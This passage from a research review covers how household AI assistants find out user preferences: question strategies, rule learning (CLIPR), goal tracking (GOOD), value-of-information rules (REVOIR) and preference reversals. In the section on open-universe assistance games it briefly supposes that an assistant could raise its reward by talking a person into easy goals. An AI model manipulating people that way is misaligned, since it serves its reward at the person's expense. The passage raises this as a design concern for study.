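The groups were also fairly small. On the article task, 30 people wrote descriptions and 92 answered GATE's questions. If opinion on an article is evenly divided, chance alone could produce a gap of about 20 percentage points between the groups. Writing a description could also change people's views, and the comparison would not show any change the groups shared.

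The result is decent evidence that GATE didn't push most people strongly in the same direction, since such a push would probably have shown up across many test cases. To find out whether individuals changed, researchers would need to ask the same people before and after the conversation. They would also need a group that answered twice without a conversation in between, because some people give different answers the second time anyway.

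### Turning a conversation into written rules

GATE keeps the whole conversation, and a language model must interpret it again for each request. CLIPR, the system presented in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026), instead turns the conversation into a short list of rules. It starts with about ten example tasks, each with several possible actions but no indication of which one the user would prefer. A language model looks for differences between the actions that the conversation hasn't covered yet and asks about them. For example, if some drinks are hot and others cold, it asks which the user likes. It stops when it judges that it has enough information or reaches a limit on questions, and then writes the rules.

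CLIPR keeps checking the rules as it works. The user accepts each decision or names the action they wanted. If accuracy in the latest batch of decisions drops well below its usual level (by more than 1.5 standard deviations in the main tests), CLIPR uses a language model to check the rules for gaps and may ask the user another question. For example, if accuracy was usually 80% with a standard deviation of 8 points, a drop below 68% would trigger this check.

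CLIPR adopts a revised set of rules only if it does at least as well as the old set on decisions the user has already judged. When a simulated user deliberately gave misleading answers, this check rejected 25 of the 33 proposed revisions. But it can't catch a bad rule about something that hasn't come up yet, such as cooking for guests.

A person can read the rules and correct them, which is useful because the rules can contain small errors. In one excerpt, a user asked CLIPR to avoid caffeine after 2 pm, and it wrote a rule to avoid caffeinated drinks after lunch. A coffee at 1 pm would be fine with the user but might break the rule. A model can also misapply a good rule. In another example, CLIPR had to choose between hot coffee, iced tea and cola at 3 pm. The model picked iced tea, calling it "non-caffeinated style", although iced tea normally contains caffeine. All three drinks probably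 broke the rule, so a sensible assistant would have pointed this out or offered water.

Hyk and Saisubramanian tested CLIPR on three collections of household tasks. They took requests that depend on personal preference from AmbiK, the set of ambiguous kitchen instructions described earlier. In Housekeep, the system chose one of eight places for a misplaced object. In Mobile Manipulation, it fetched things for someone with fixed rankings, such as Coke over Pepsi over Sprite. Each collection had one invented set of preferences, and Claude Opus 4.6 played the user. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions, averaged over four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

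| | AmbiK | Housekeep | Mobile Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPR | 83.3 | 47.8 | 67.1 |
| GATE | 64.0 | 33.8 | 60.3 |
| CIPHER, which learns from the user's corrections | 72.8 | 44.4 | 57.7 |
| TidyBot, which summarises example decisions as rules | 75.3 | 35.5 | 31.0 |
| Example decisions with the right answers | 82.8 | 38.1 | 27.4 |
| No information about the user | 50.3 | 28.0 | 30.8 |

The table gives the better of CIPHER's two versions. The other version and two further methods also scored below CLIPR on all three collections. CLIPR made far fewer language model calls than CIPHER, up to 96% fewer. But it got fewer than half of the Housekeep placements right, and its results there varied a lot between models.

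CLIPR's lead over GATE may mean that written rules work better than a raw transcript, as Hyk and Saisubramanian suggest, but CLIPR also received example tasks before choosing its questions and could revise its rules after mistakes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing rules. On a fourth collection of kitchen tasks, again with a simulated user, GATE with 15 turns of conversation performed about as well as CLIPR, scoring 100% on familiar kinds of task and 96.3% on new ones, compared with 94.6% and 97.6% for CLIPR.

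Thirty people aged 18 to 30 also tried CLIPR, GATE and CIPHER on this fourth collection. CLIPR and GATE could each ask up to five open questions at the start. On 14 familiar kinds of task, CLIPR got 84.0% right, GATE 69.5% and CIPHER 61.4%. On 41 new ones, CLIPR got 87.3% right, GATE 85.3% and CIPHER 80.5%. The new tasks involved, for example, different company, a different time of day or unfamiliar objects, and some had nothing to do with kitchens.

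CLIPR led GATE by about two tasks out of the 14 familiar ones and by less than one out of the 41 new ones, and only the lead on familiar tasks was statistically significant. So the rules and the transcripts both carried over well to new situations. Participants found CLIPR less effortful and less frustrating than the other two methods, and 29 of the 30 agreed that its rules represented their preferences accurately. That is encouraging, but people can agree with a general rule and still choose differently when they see the result.

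The rules usually worked when a different language model used them, and sometimes worked better than the rules that model had learned itself. This would let a household switch assistants without starting again. How well the rules transferred depended on the task and the pair of models, so the new assistant should check them on a few ordinary chores first.

In all of these tests the system chose from a list of actions. Hyk and Saisubramanian argue that the same rules could guide open-ended tasks, but they haven't tested this. The rules will be harder to apply without such a list, because a rule like "prefer healthier snacks" doesn't help an assistant come up with the snacks.

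### How the listener affects what people say

People adjust what they say to whoever is listening. In *Pack It My Way*, Kotapati, Gao and Lin (2026) had 12 people correct a robot arm that was packing objects into a container. Each person did this once through a human expert, who controlled the arm remotely while the person talked, and once through a voice agent that turned a single spoken instruction into a position.

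In the three tasks, participants had to protect a fragile object from a heavy one, pack objects more tightly or loosely, or put an object near another of the same kind. In each task, the robot first placed an object without knowing the preference, and the participant corrected it. The experimenters then moved the other objects, and the robot tried to apply the same preference to the new layout.

People said less to the voice agent in all three tasks, and the difference was significant for protecting and grouping. This was partly because the voice agent understood only certain types of command, such as "5 cm to the left of Object 1", and participants had a card listing them. It also used fixed keywords instead of a language model, so the study doesn't show how people would talk to a current AI assistant.

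The shorter instructions did little harm to the corrected placements. Packing quality was equivalent for the two listeners on tight or loose packing and on grouping, but the study couldn't establish equivalence for protecting the fragile object. Longer instructions were not associated with better packing.

The main difference was that, after the objects moved, grouping became significantly worse for preferences given through the voice agent but not for those given through the human expert. Kotapati and colleagues suggest that the robot lost the meaning of the request. When someone said "group it with Object 2", it stored a direction and a distance, but not why the objects belonged together.

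If the unrelated object moves and the robot keeps to the stored direction, the grouping score could fall. The score is 1 − r / (r + u), where r is the distance to the related object and u is the distance to the unrelated one. An object 5 cm from its partner and 15 cm from the unrelated object scores 0.75. After the move, it could still be 5 cm from its partner but only 10 cm from the unrelated object, which would lower the score to 0.67.

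This can't be the whole explanation, because the robot stored the human expert's corrections in the same form. With only 12 participants, a significant fall in one condition but not the other isn't good evidence that the two differ. Even so, an assistant should store the reason along with the position, so that "keep the mugs with the coffee things" still makes sense after someone moves the kettle.

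Eight participants found the human expert and the voice agent equally easy to talk to. Five considered the expert more reliable, three the agent, and four saw no difference. Kotapati and colleagues recommend that a voice agent show how it has interpreted a correction and let the person change that interpretation before the robot moves.

### Choosing between types of question

Open questions are best near the start, when the assistant doesn't know which features matter. They let the person mention something nobody thought to ask about, such as a toaster they find ugly. But people may not say much. When Kwon and colleagues asked 20 people questions about an object in a picture, 89% of the answers to open questions were three words or fewer. The language model that played the user in their simulations wrote whole paragraphs. A method that works well with a talkative simulated user may therefore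 yield much less information with a real one.

Yes-or-no questions suit an assistant that has narrowed the possibilities to a few. Kwon and colleagues' participants took a median of 2.7 seconds to answer a yes-or-no question and 9.3 seconds to answer an open one, and all 20 preferred yes-or-no questions. Three yes-or-no answers would take about eight seconds and could identify one cupboard out of eight. If more than eight cupboards are equally likely, it may be quicker to ask "which cupboard?" The participants could see the object, though, so they didn't have to work out what they wanted, and questions about preferences would probably take longer.

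A wrong answer to a yes-or-no question does more harm if the assistant throws out every option that doesn't fit it. A person with a 10% chance of error on each question has only a 73% chance of answering three correctly. Kwon and colleagues' simulated robot normally found the right object in 23.7% of searches. This fell to 17.1% when a fifth of the answers were wrong, but only to 21.2% when the person said "I don't know" a fifth of the time. This is another reason for an assistant to accept "I don't know". It should also lower the probability of options that don't fit instead of throwing them out, as in the earlier calculations, so that a later answer can bring them back.

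Example-based questions are useful for finding exceptions and, like comparisons, for learning preferences that are hard to describe. Explaining what the assistant is unsure about can help, but it can also lead the assistant to misread the person's choice. In the study by Merker and colleagues, the robot named the features it was trying to learn about, then treated the person's choice as based only on those features. If the person had chosen a movement because it kept the coffee upright, the robot could wrongly infer a preference about how close it should come to people. A brief reason from the person would help prevent this.

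An assistant can use all three types of question in one short conversation, provided the answers would change what it does and the person has an opinion. In a new kitchen, it could start by asking what the person likes to have close by when they cook. If they mention tea and coffee, it could ask whether everything for hot drinks should go near the kettle. If they say yes, it could ask about a few borderline cases, such as the spare mugs or a large bag of coffee beans, before writing the answer down as a rule.

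## Tracking possible goals and deciding whether to ask or act

Even a good question interrupts the person, and the assistant eventually has to stop asking and act. To decide when, it needs a record of what the person might want and a way to judge whether another answer would improve the result.

Researchers often describe this situation as an assistance game, in which two players, a person and an assistant, receive the same reward but only the person knows what it depends on. A full description lists the possible states of the kitchen, what each player can do, how their actions change the kitchen, the person's hidden preferences, and the reward for each state given those preferences. The assistant infers the preferences from what the person says and does.

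Both players receive the same reward, so the assistant gains nothing by pursuing the wrong goal. Asking a question can therefore be its best move, even though asking doesn't tidy anything. A machine with a fixed target for tidiness would have no reason to ask what the person wants. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a house-building assistant in Minecraft to play a game of this kind, in which the hidden preference was the blueprint.

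### Goals that appear during the conversation

In the usual version of the game, the person has one fixed preference, and the designer knows beforehand which preferences are possible. Ma and colleagues argue that neither assumption holds in ordinary conversation. The shopper described earlier, who began with "buy cake ingredients" and added "no dairy" after a question, didn't start with a finished list for the assistant to uncover.

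Ma and colleagues' open-universe assistance game replaces the single preference with a set of goals written in ordinary language. The set can grow when the person mentions something new, shrink when the assistant achieves a goal, and change when the person has second thoughts. The idea comes from planning problems in which the number of objects is unknown, as when a shopping program has no full list of a shop's stock. The game applies this idea to the person's goals.

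The reward in this game is the number of current goals the assistant has satisfied. This is simple, but it gives every goal the same weight. If the goals are "no dairy" and two favourite brands, a basket that contains butter but gets both brands right scores 2, while a dairy-free basket with the wrong brands scores 1. The assistant could also raise its reward by talking the person into several easy goals. If the person's preferences are fixed, this can't happen, because the conversation can only reveal them.

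Ma and colleagues say that nobody can solve this game exactly because there is no limit to the goals a person could express. They propose a practical approximation called GOOD (Goals from Open-ended Dialogue).

### How GOOD works

Suppose someone says, "Tidy up a bit, my parents are coming for lunch." GOOD has a language model propose several sets of goals that would explain the remark. One set might be "clear the dining table and leave the kettle out", and another "clear every surface". These can include goals the person hasn't mentioned, such as hiding the laundry. After each round of conversation, the model revises the list and adds new candidates.

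GOOD then removes goal sets that have become unlikely or that the assistant has already achieved. To rank the rest, it samples 30% of the possible pairs and asks a language model which set in each pair is more likely, given the conversation. The set the model picks gets two win points, and the other gets two loss points. If the model rates both as equally likely, each gets one win point, and if it rates both as equally unlikely, each gets one loss point.

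A goal set that wins three comparisons and loses one has 6 win points and 2 loss points, so its mean score is 6 / (6 + 2) = 0.75. The published pseudocode adds one point to each total before calculating the mean, which gives 7 / (7 + 3) = 0.70. This keeps a set from getting a perfect score after a single win.

In GOOD, a set is ready to act on if its mean is at least 0.85 and its variance, a measure of how uncertain the score is, is at most 0.02. The set in the example has a variance of 0.019, so it fails only on the mean. Three wins and no losses would give a mean of 0.875, which is high enough. A set with one loss would need at least eight wins.

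In the last step, a language model chooses the next action. Its input is the conversation, the sets that passed, and the sets that didn't, which it can ask about. For the lunch visit, it might clear the dining table straight away and ask whether the laundry should go upstairs.

A score of 0.75 is a win rate against the other candidates the model proposed, not a 75% chance that the person wants those goals. Ma and colleagues tested the ranking step separately on 30 multiple-choice questions. When rephrasings of the right answer were among 20 candidates, pairwise comparisons put one of them first every time, while asking a model for the likeliest candidate worked 59% to 63% of the time. But when the model had to write its own candidates, the pairwise method found the right answer only 33% of the time, about the same as the simpler methods. Ranking therefore works well once the right goal is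 among the candidates. However, the test used questions with known answers, and a model can't learn from its training whether these particular parents mind seeing the laundry.

### Whether more votes mean more evidence

GOOD's variance falls as the comparisons add up, because its formula treats them as independent evidence. But they all come from the same model reading the same conversation. If the model has mistaken a dairy allergy for a passing fad, that mistake will affect every comparison involving dairy.

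Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much language models' mistakes overlap when they judge which of two answers is better. They use a standard formula:

effective number of votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of votes and ρ is the average correlation between the voters' errors. The errors of ten judges (five models, each with two prompt styles) had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. Better models still made correlated errors. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one test, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. The formula measures lost information and doesn't predict how often a majority will be right.

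Repeated votes by one model overlap even more. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for panels made from a single Qwen3 model, and 0.66 to 0.71 for panels made from a MiniMax model. By the formula above, ten such votes are equivalent to between 1.0 and 1.4 independent ones. Repetition still helps somewhat, because a model may give different verdicts on the same question. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that it took an average of 11 votes for the majority to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict of 50 votes. But a consistent verdict can still be wrong, for instance if the model tends to favour whichever option comes first.

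These studies asked for several verdicts on the same pair, while GOOD mostly compares different pairs, so its votes may overlap less. If they overlap as much, its variance is far too low. The four comparisons in the example would then provide about as much information as one, and the variance would rise from 0.019 to 0.047, well above the limit. GOOD's points system makes this worse by counting each clear win or loss as two observations. An assistant should therefore gain much more confidence from something new the person says or does than from consulting the same model again.

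### What GOOD achieved

Ma and colleagues tested GOOD on grocery shopping, a simulated household robot and computer programming. A language model played the users, following written profiles. In the robot tests, one user wanted a tidy desk, while another felt most comfortable with their things spread out. The comparison systems used either the full conversation or a summary of it, and kept no list of goals.

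In each domain, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat the comparison systems at the task itself, for a modest extra cost per round. The gaps were larger for the robot and for programming than for groceries, where many different baskets would suit the same person. This evidence is weaker than it first appears, because GOOD was tested in seven configurations and each comparison system in only one, and the best of seven will often look good by luck.

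GOOD also scored much higher on whether a reader could trace each action to a goal. Ma and colleagues say this gap is by design, because the other systems had no goals to show. Visible goals are still useful in practice, because someone who sees "hide the laundry" on the list can delete it before the assistant starts.

GOOD gives a language model a list of uncertain goals and lets the model decide whether to ask or act, without calculating whether a question is worth the person's time. Patel and colleagues found that such models ask too few questions, which is a reason to want a more explicit rule.

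### Information gain and the value of information

One such rule is to ask the question with the highest information gain. Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis (2023) tested this rule in *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning*, using 150 simulated shopping tasks where the user wanted one of ten similar products. GPT-4 wrote eight yes-or-no questions at a time and checked which products fitted each possible answer. The program then asked the most informative question. After three questions, it found the right product more often than GPT-4 did after choosing four questions itself.

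The method assumes that one product is right and all the others are equally bad. Under that assumption, reducing uncertainty is a good guide to which question to ask, but in a kitchen, some mistakes matter far more than others.

Suppose an assistant is making breakfast and could ask which of two mugs the person wants, or whether they are allergic to nuts. It thinks the person is equally likely to want either mug, and choosing the wrong one reduces utility by 0.2. It thinks there is a 0.1 probability that they are allergic. Serving nuts reduces utility by 10 if the person is allergic, and leaving nuts out reduces it by 0.5 if the person isn't.

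| | Which mug? | Allergic to nuts? |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 1 bit | 0.47 bits |
| Best action without asking | Pick either mug | Leave the nuts out |
| Average loss without asking | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 |
| Average loss after a correct answer | 0 | 0 |
| Value of information | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| Value after subtracting a question cost of 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.25 |

An assistant that chose questions by information gain would ask about the mug, while one that chose by value of information would ask about the allergy. If each question carries a penalty of 0.2, only the allergy question is worth asking.

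The allergy question is valuable here because it lets the nine people in ten who aren't allergic have nuts on their porridge. It doesn't prevent an allergic reaction, because serving nuts without asking would lose 0.1 × 10 = 1 on average, so a sensible assistant that couldn't ask would leave them out. If the person would hardly miss the nuts, so that leaving them out lost only 0.05, asking would gain 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 on average and wouldn't be worth it. The value of a question depends on how good the safe option is, as well as on how bad the mistake would be.

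*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a rule for language models. The assistant estimates how good its best action would be if it acted now. For each question it could ask, it also estimates how good its best action would be after each possible answer, and averages these estimates, weighted by how likely each answer is. The question's value is how much this average exceeds the estimate for acting now. The assistant subtracts a penalty for asking from each question's value and asks the question with the highest result, or acts if no result is above zero.

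Dong and colleagues compared the rule with asking a fixed number of questions, and with asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. The tests included guessing an animal, where a right answer was worth 1, and diagnosing a disease, where it was worth 10. In 18 of 20 combinations of task and question cost, the rule matched or beat the best alternative, even though they had tuned the alternatives by hand for each case. A single confidence threshold can't easily suit both tasks, because 80% certainty is plenty for an animal game and may be too little for a diagnosis.

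### Comparing asking with acting

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a system built on the same principle. REVOIR also takes into account that the person may correct the assistant later. One of its tests uses ambiguous questions such as "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?", which has different answers for the 1947 film, the 1994 remake and the television versions.

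REVOIR has a language model write five interpretations of the question and score how well each fits the conversation so far, then rescales the scores into weights that add up to one. The model also writes five questions it could ask. For each question, it simulates how a person with each interpretation in mind would reply, which takes 25 simulated replies. After each reply, it updates the weights, drafts a new answer and estimates how good that answer would be. REVOIR asks its best question only if the expected result, minus the effort of reading and replying, is better than the expected result of answering now.

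Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also built an information-gain version, which uses the same procedure but rewards the assistant for how sure it is about the interpretation, whether or not that improves the final answer. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, REVOIR's best correctness score was 0.55 out of 1, with 5.6 questions on average. The information-gain version asked up to nine questions and stayed just below 0.54. The difference in correctness is tiny, and REVOIR's main benefit is that the user has fewer questions to answer.

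Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested whether models would work this out with more reasoning. GPT-5.4-mini could reason before each step and choose whether to ask or answer, at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" level, it asked for very few clarifications, and its answers didn't consistently improve. They suggest that the model used the extra reasoning to write a better answer rather than to check whether it had understood the question. They saw similar trends in Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. All three are small, fast models, and larger ones may behave differently.

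When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered directly, it often listed every actor who had played the part. These answers scored higher than those of any method that asked questions, though the scoring didn't penalise length. A household assistant can sometimes cover several possible preferences too, for example by serving the milk in a jug beside the coffee, but it can't put the same mugs in two cupboards.

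### When the person can correct a mistake

Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that the mugs go in the top cupboard, with the remaining probability spread over several other places. Putting them in the right place is worth 1, and putting them anywhere else is worth 0. Asking always produces the right answer but subtracts 0.1, so it is worth 0.9. If the person will never correct the result, acting now is worth only 0.6, so the assistant should ask.

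Now suppose the person can correct the assistant, at a cost of 0.2. There is a 40% chance that they will need to, so acting now is worth

0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.92

which is slightly better than asking. In general, if a correction fully repairs the mistake, the assistant should go ahead whenever the chance of a mistake times the cost of a correction is less than the cost of a question. REVOIR uses a similar calculation. It estimates the chance of a correction as one minus the weight of its likeliest interpretation, which would also be 0.4 here.

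In the question-answering test, REVOIR asked fewer questions when the user could correct it, as expected. With the most generous allowance for long messages, it asked 5.6 questions on average when nobody could correct it. When the user could, it asked 2.6 and received 1.3 corrections, so the user responded about four times in total. The information-gain version still asked 8.5 questions and received 1.7 corrections. With the strictest allowance, REVOIR's questions fell from 1.9 to 1.0, but the total including corrections rose slightly, to 2.2.

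Real corrections are often less helpful than this calculation assumes. In *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), 19 people worked with an AI planner on jobs such as scheduling drivers. After a wrong plan, 43% of people's replies left out the fact that would have fixed it, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary simulated user. In the mug example, if the assistant gets only one correction and it identifies the right place only 57% of the time, acting now is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × (0.57 − 0.2) = 0.75. Asking is then the better choice again, provided the person answers questions more fully than they correct mistakes. If the person says only "no, not there", the assistant has learned very little and should ask "where would you like them?"

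### Learning to ask about breakfast

ADAPT, the set of simulated breakfast tasks from Patel and colleagues, tests whether an assistant can find out what someone wants and then do it. It pairs 8 tasks, such as making toast and coffee, with 16 invented users, for 128 combinations. The assistant works in a text-based home, where it has to search the cupboards to see what is there, and it can question a language model that plays the user. The users' preferences cover ingredients, toppings, the order of the work and where to serve the food. For example, a user might want non-dairy milk, or cereal in the bowl before the milk.

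Patel and colleagues wrote a short program for each preference, which checks whether the assistant satisfied it, violated it or never faced a situation where it applied. The preference satisfaction rate is

satisfied / (satisfied + violated)

An assistant scores 67% if it satisfies four preferences and violates two. If it doesn't make the tea, every preference about the tea counts as violated, so the score reflects cooking ability as well as understanding of the preferences. A language model that was given all the preferences from the start scored only 65.5%, because it made mistakes such as toasting the bread but leaving out the butter.

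Patel and colleagues also developed a training method, Reflection-DPO. A "student" model attempts a task without access to the user's preferences. At each step, a "teacher" model that has the preferences produces the action it would have taken. If the actions differ, the student generates a question whose answer might have led it to choose the teacher's action. For example, if the teacher adds almonds to the cereal, the question might be about toppings. The method keeps the question if the user's answer makes the student sufficiently more likely to choose the teacher's action. Otherwise it keeps the teacher's action, unless the student would have been very unlikely to choose it. Direct preference optimisation then trains the student to favour the kept question or action over its original action.

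Training on the questions was essential. When Patel and colleagues trained the student on the teacher's actions alone, it satisfied only about 17% of preferences, fewer than an untrained model that never asked anything. It had probably learned to act as if the preferences were already known, but not how to find them out.

The table compares the main methods, all of which used Llama 3.1 70B. Known users are those whose preferences appeared in training or, for REVOIR, in the examples it received.

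| | Preferences satisfied, known users (%) | Preferences satisfied, new users (%) | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5 | 28.6 | 0 |
| Reasons before each step (ReAct) | 36.1 | 36.8 | 2 |
| Reflection-DPO | 44.1 | 42.9 | 10 |
| Asks before every action | 52.1 | 50.8 | 22 |
| REVOIR without examples | 51.5 | 49.5 | 2 |
| REVOIR with examples | 58.8 | 56.0 | 2 |
| Knows the preferences already | 65.5 | 65.5 | 0 |

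With examples, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences, against 43% to 44% for Reflection-DPO, and asked about a fifth as many questions. The examples were other users' complete preference profiles, which REVOIR used to guess what a new user might care about. For known users, the examples also included the profile of the person it was serving, so 56% is the better estimate of how it would do with a new user. A new household assistant might not have any such profiles, so the fairest estimate for it is REVOIR's result without examples, 49.5%. That is still higher than Reflection-DPO and close to the assistant that asked before every action. That assistant wasted some of its 22 questions on things it could have checked itself, such as whether the stove was on medium heat.

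Most of REVOIR's improvement without examples came from tracking preferences separately. Its best version gives each possible preference its own probability, such as 0.7 for "wants non-dairy milk", while another version gives probabilities to complete profiles. Without examples, the profile version satisfied only 33% to 36% of preferences, no better than ReAct, although it used the same value-of-information rule for asking and asked about as many questions. The ADAPT comparison also had no information-gain version, so it doesn't show whether value of information or information gain leads to better questions about breakfast.

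As with the blocks in Minecraft, separate probabilities don't capture connections between preferences. For example, someone who wants oat milk in their coffee probably wants it on their cereal too. With good examples, complete profiles did much better (48% to 50% for new users), perhaps because the examples show which preferences tend to go together.

### Looking only one question ahead

REVOIR and the rule from Dong and colleagues both estimate the value of asking one question and then acting. But some questions are useful only when asked together. Suppose an assistant can make cereal, worth 0.6, or pancakes, worth 1 if the person is hungry and has time to eat them, and 0 otherwise. The two conditions are independent, and each has a probability of 0.5. If the assistant learns only that the person is hungry, or only that they have time, pancakes are worth 0.5 on average, so it still makes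 cereal. Each question alone therefore has a value of zero, and an assistant using a one-step rule asks neither.

If the assistant asked both questions, it could make pancakes in the quarter of cases where they suit the person. The average result would be 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.7, an improvement of 0.1. Even after subtracting 0.02 for each question, asking is clearly worthwhile, particularly since the assistant can skip the second question if the answer to the first is no.

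Tang and colleagues found the same pattern in a realistic planning problem, where an AI system had to plan rides for two vehicles without knowing that no ride could last longer than 25 minutes. Learning that rule changed the best plan only if the planner already knew the other missing facts. The researchers used optimisation software to calculate how much each missing fact mattered in 43 tasks, and tested four leading language models. The models uncovered only slightly more of the facts that changed the best plan (39% to 52%) than of those that didn't (32% to 41%). The tasks involved routes and staff rotas, and the models had to ask about specific people or vehicles, so an assistant at home might learn more from a general question.

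Looking one step ahead also ignores how an answer helps with later decisions. The mug question saves only 0.1 at one breakfast, but if the assistant remembers the answer, it saves 0.1 every morning. By the third breakfast it has saved 0.3, more than the 0.2 lost by asking. An assistant that will serve the same person for years should therefore ask more than these rules suggest, especially at the start.

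REVOIR may also underestimate its uncertainty. On ADAPT, each question carried a penalty of just 0.0005, so one more would have been worthwhile if it raised the satisfaction rate by more than 0.05 percentage points. REVOIR still stopped after about two questions, with many preferences unmet. Some of those failures were probably cooking mistakes, but more questions would likely have helped. The same language model generates the person's possible preferences, simulates their replies and evaluates the results, so if a nut allergy is never among the preferences it generates, REVOIR will assign no value to asking about one.

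These tests used simulated users, who may not behave like real people. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues asked nine people to judge conversations from the question-answering test. The people would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected, so real users might correct an assistant less often than the simulated user did.

### Who decides what a question costs

Somebody has to choose the numerical penalties that these rules assign to asking a question and making a mistake. In the question-answering test, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues based the penalty on length. In the main setup, the assistant could write 100 words and the user 50 without penalty. Beyond that, the penalty rose steadily, reaching 1, the value of a perfect answer, at twice the limit. This makes sense for typing but fits a home less well. A short question like "Are you allergic to nuts?" is a much bigger nuisance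 if the person is asleep or in a meeting.

Setting penalties for mistakes is harder. In the breakfast example, the penalty is 10 for serving nuts to an allergic person and 0.2 for using the wrong mug, which makes an allergic reaction only as bad as 50 wrong mugs. Few people would agree with that. If the assistant also thinks the probability of an allergy is only 0.01, the expected penalty is 0.1 for serving nuts and about 0.5 for leaving them out. Asking would reduce the expected penalty by only 0.1, which is less than the 0.2 penalty for asking, so the assistant would serve the nuts without asking.

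If an allergic reaction counts as a loss of 1,000, serving nuts loses 10 on average. The assistant would then leave them out by default, and a question that saves about 0.5 becomes worth asking. A developer can't expect users to supply numbers like these. It would be safer to treat allergies and other dangers as hard constraints that the assistant must check before it starts, and to use estimated losses for ordinary matters like mugs.

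### Actions that can't be undone

The case for acting first depends on being able to repair a mistake, and nobody can recover a letter once the recycling lorry has taken it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also give irreversible consequences as a reason to ask first rather than risk acting on a misunderstanding. In REVOIR's calculation, a correction is worth less when it can't restore what the person has lost, which lowers the value of acting and makes asking more attractive.

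The assistant may also have an option that avoids both the risk and the question. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the pile of post by the fruit bowl contains something the person needs. Throwing that away would lose 20, so recycling the pile loses 1 on average. Putting the pile in a drawer loses only about 0.1, because the person may have to sort it later. The drawer is therefore better than asking, which loses 0.2. Cooks similarly add too little salt at first because they can add more later but can't take any out.

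Sometimes there is no drawer to put the post in. If the person wants unneeded post gone before their parents arrive, and leaving it out would mean a loss of 0.8, the assistant's average loss is 0.76 if it leaves the pile and 1 if it recycles it. Asking would avoid the loss of 0.76, which is almost four times the loss from asking, so the assistant should ask before it touches the post.

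## Helping people who have not yet formed a preference

Rules for deciding when to ask assume that the person has an answer. Someone who has just moved into a flat with a stone worktop may never have thought about how to clean it, and asking at a better time won't give them a preference.

Psychologists have found that people often form a preference while someone is asking about it, and that the way of asking affects the preference they form. *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes* (Bettman, Luce and Payne, 1998) attributes this to people's limited capacity to process information. Shoppers often have no well-defined preference, so they use whatever strategy suits the decision. These findings contradict what *Knowing What You Want* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes as an article of faith among researchers, that people have fairly well-defined opinions which careful questioning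 can bring out.

### How one person can prefer both options

The classic evidence is the preference reversal, in which a person favours one option when asked one way and the other when asked another way. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, recounts a version that he and Sarah Lichtenstein ran on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, using chips worth 25 cents. A typical pair of bets was:

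- **P bet:** an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24
- **$ bet:** a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5

Both bets win nine chips on average. Players first chose which bet they would rather play, and they picked each about equally often. Later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. They priced the $ bet higher about 88% of the time. Even among players who had chosen the P bet, 87% put a higher price on the bet they had turned down.

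These answers can't both reflect a fixed ranking. Suppose someone prefers the P bet but says it is worth 8 chips and the $ bet is worth 11. If they stand by those values, an experimenter can sell them the $ bet for 11 chips, swap it for the P bet, which they prefer, and buy the P bet back for 8. They are now 3 chips poorer and have no bet. Some people in an earlier study kept to their answers even though this let the experimenter take their money repeatedly.

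Slovic's explanation is that people setting a price for a bet start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it enough for the odds, but pay more attention to the odds when choosing between bets. In a later experiment, preference reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners, which are harder to convert into a price.

Economists tried hard to get rid of preference reversals. Two of them listed 13 possible flaws in the original work, but still found reversals in their own experiments. Other researchers did eventually eliminate them, in markets where people made the same decisions repeatedly, got feedback and lost a lot of money when their choices were inconsistent. Decisions about a kitchen rarely meet these conditions.

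Slovic describes a similar result from another study, which didn't involve gambling. In it, 67% of people chose a road safety programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other people saw the same programmes with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally good. Their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. People seem to give extra weight to the most important feature when they choose, perhaps because such a choice is easy to justify.

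A household assistant could get conflicting answers by changing the form of its questions. If it shows two layouts, the person may choose the one with clear counters because that seems to be the point of tidying. If it asks how many extra steps to the kettle a clear counter is worth, the same person may say "none". Averaging the two answers won't help if the person hasn't decided how much clear counters matter compared with a shorter walk to the kettle.

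*The Synthesis of Preference* argues that many real-world preferences are stable and that laboratory experiments may exaggerate how much people construct their preferences. Experience seems to matter a lot for stability. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, compare a first-time parent, who doesn't know whether a heavy pushchair is sturdy or just awkward, with an experienced parent who is sure they want a light one.

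They tested how such preferences settle by paying 84 students to listen to unpleasant noises that differed in loudness, length and payment. Some students only read descriptions at first, and others also heard the sounds. Two further groups chose between pairs of sounds, but one of these groups had easy choices because one sound was clearly the worse deal. Preferences settled fastest among students who faced real trade-offs. In further studies, making choices and repeating them also made preferences more stable. For someone new to a kitchen, trying two layouts for a few days each may therefore be more useful than answering a long list of questions.

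### Questions, examples and explanations

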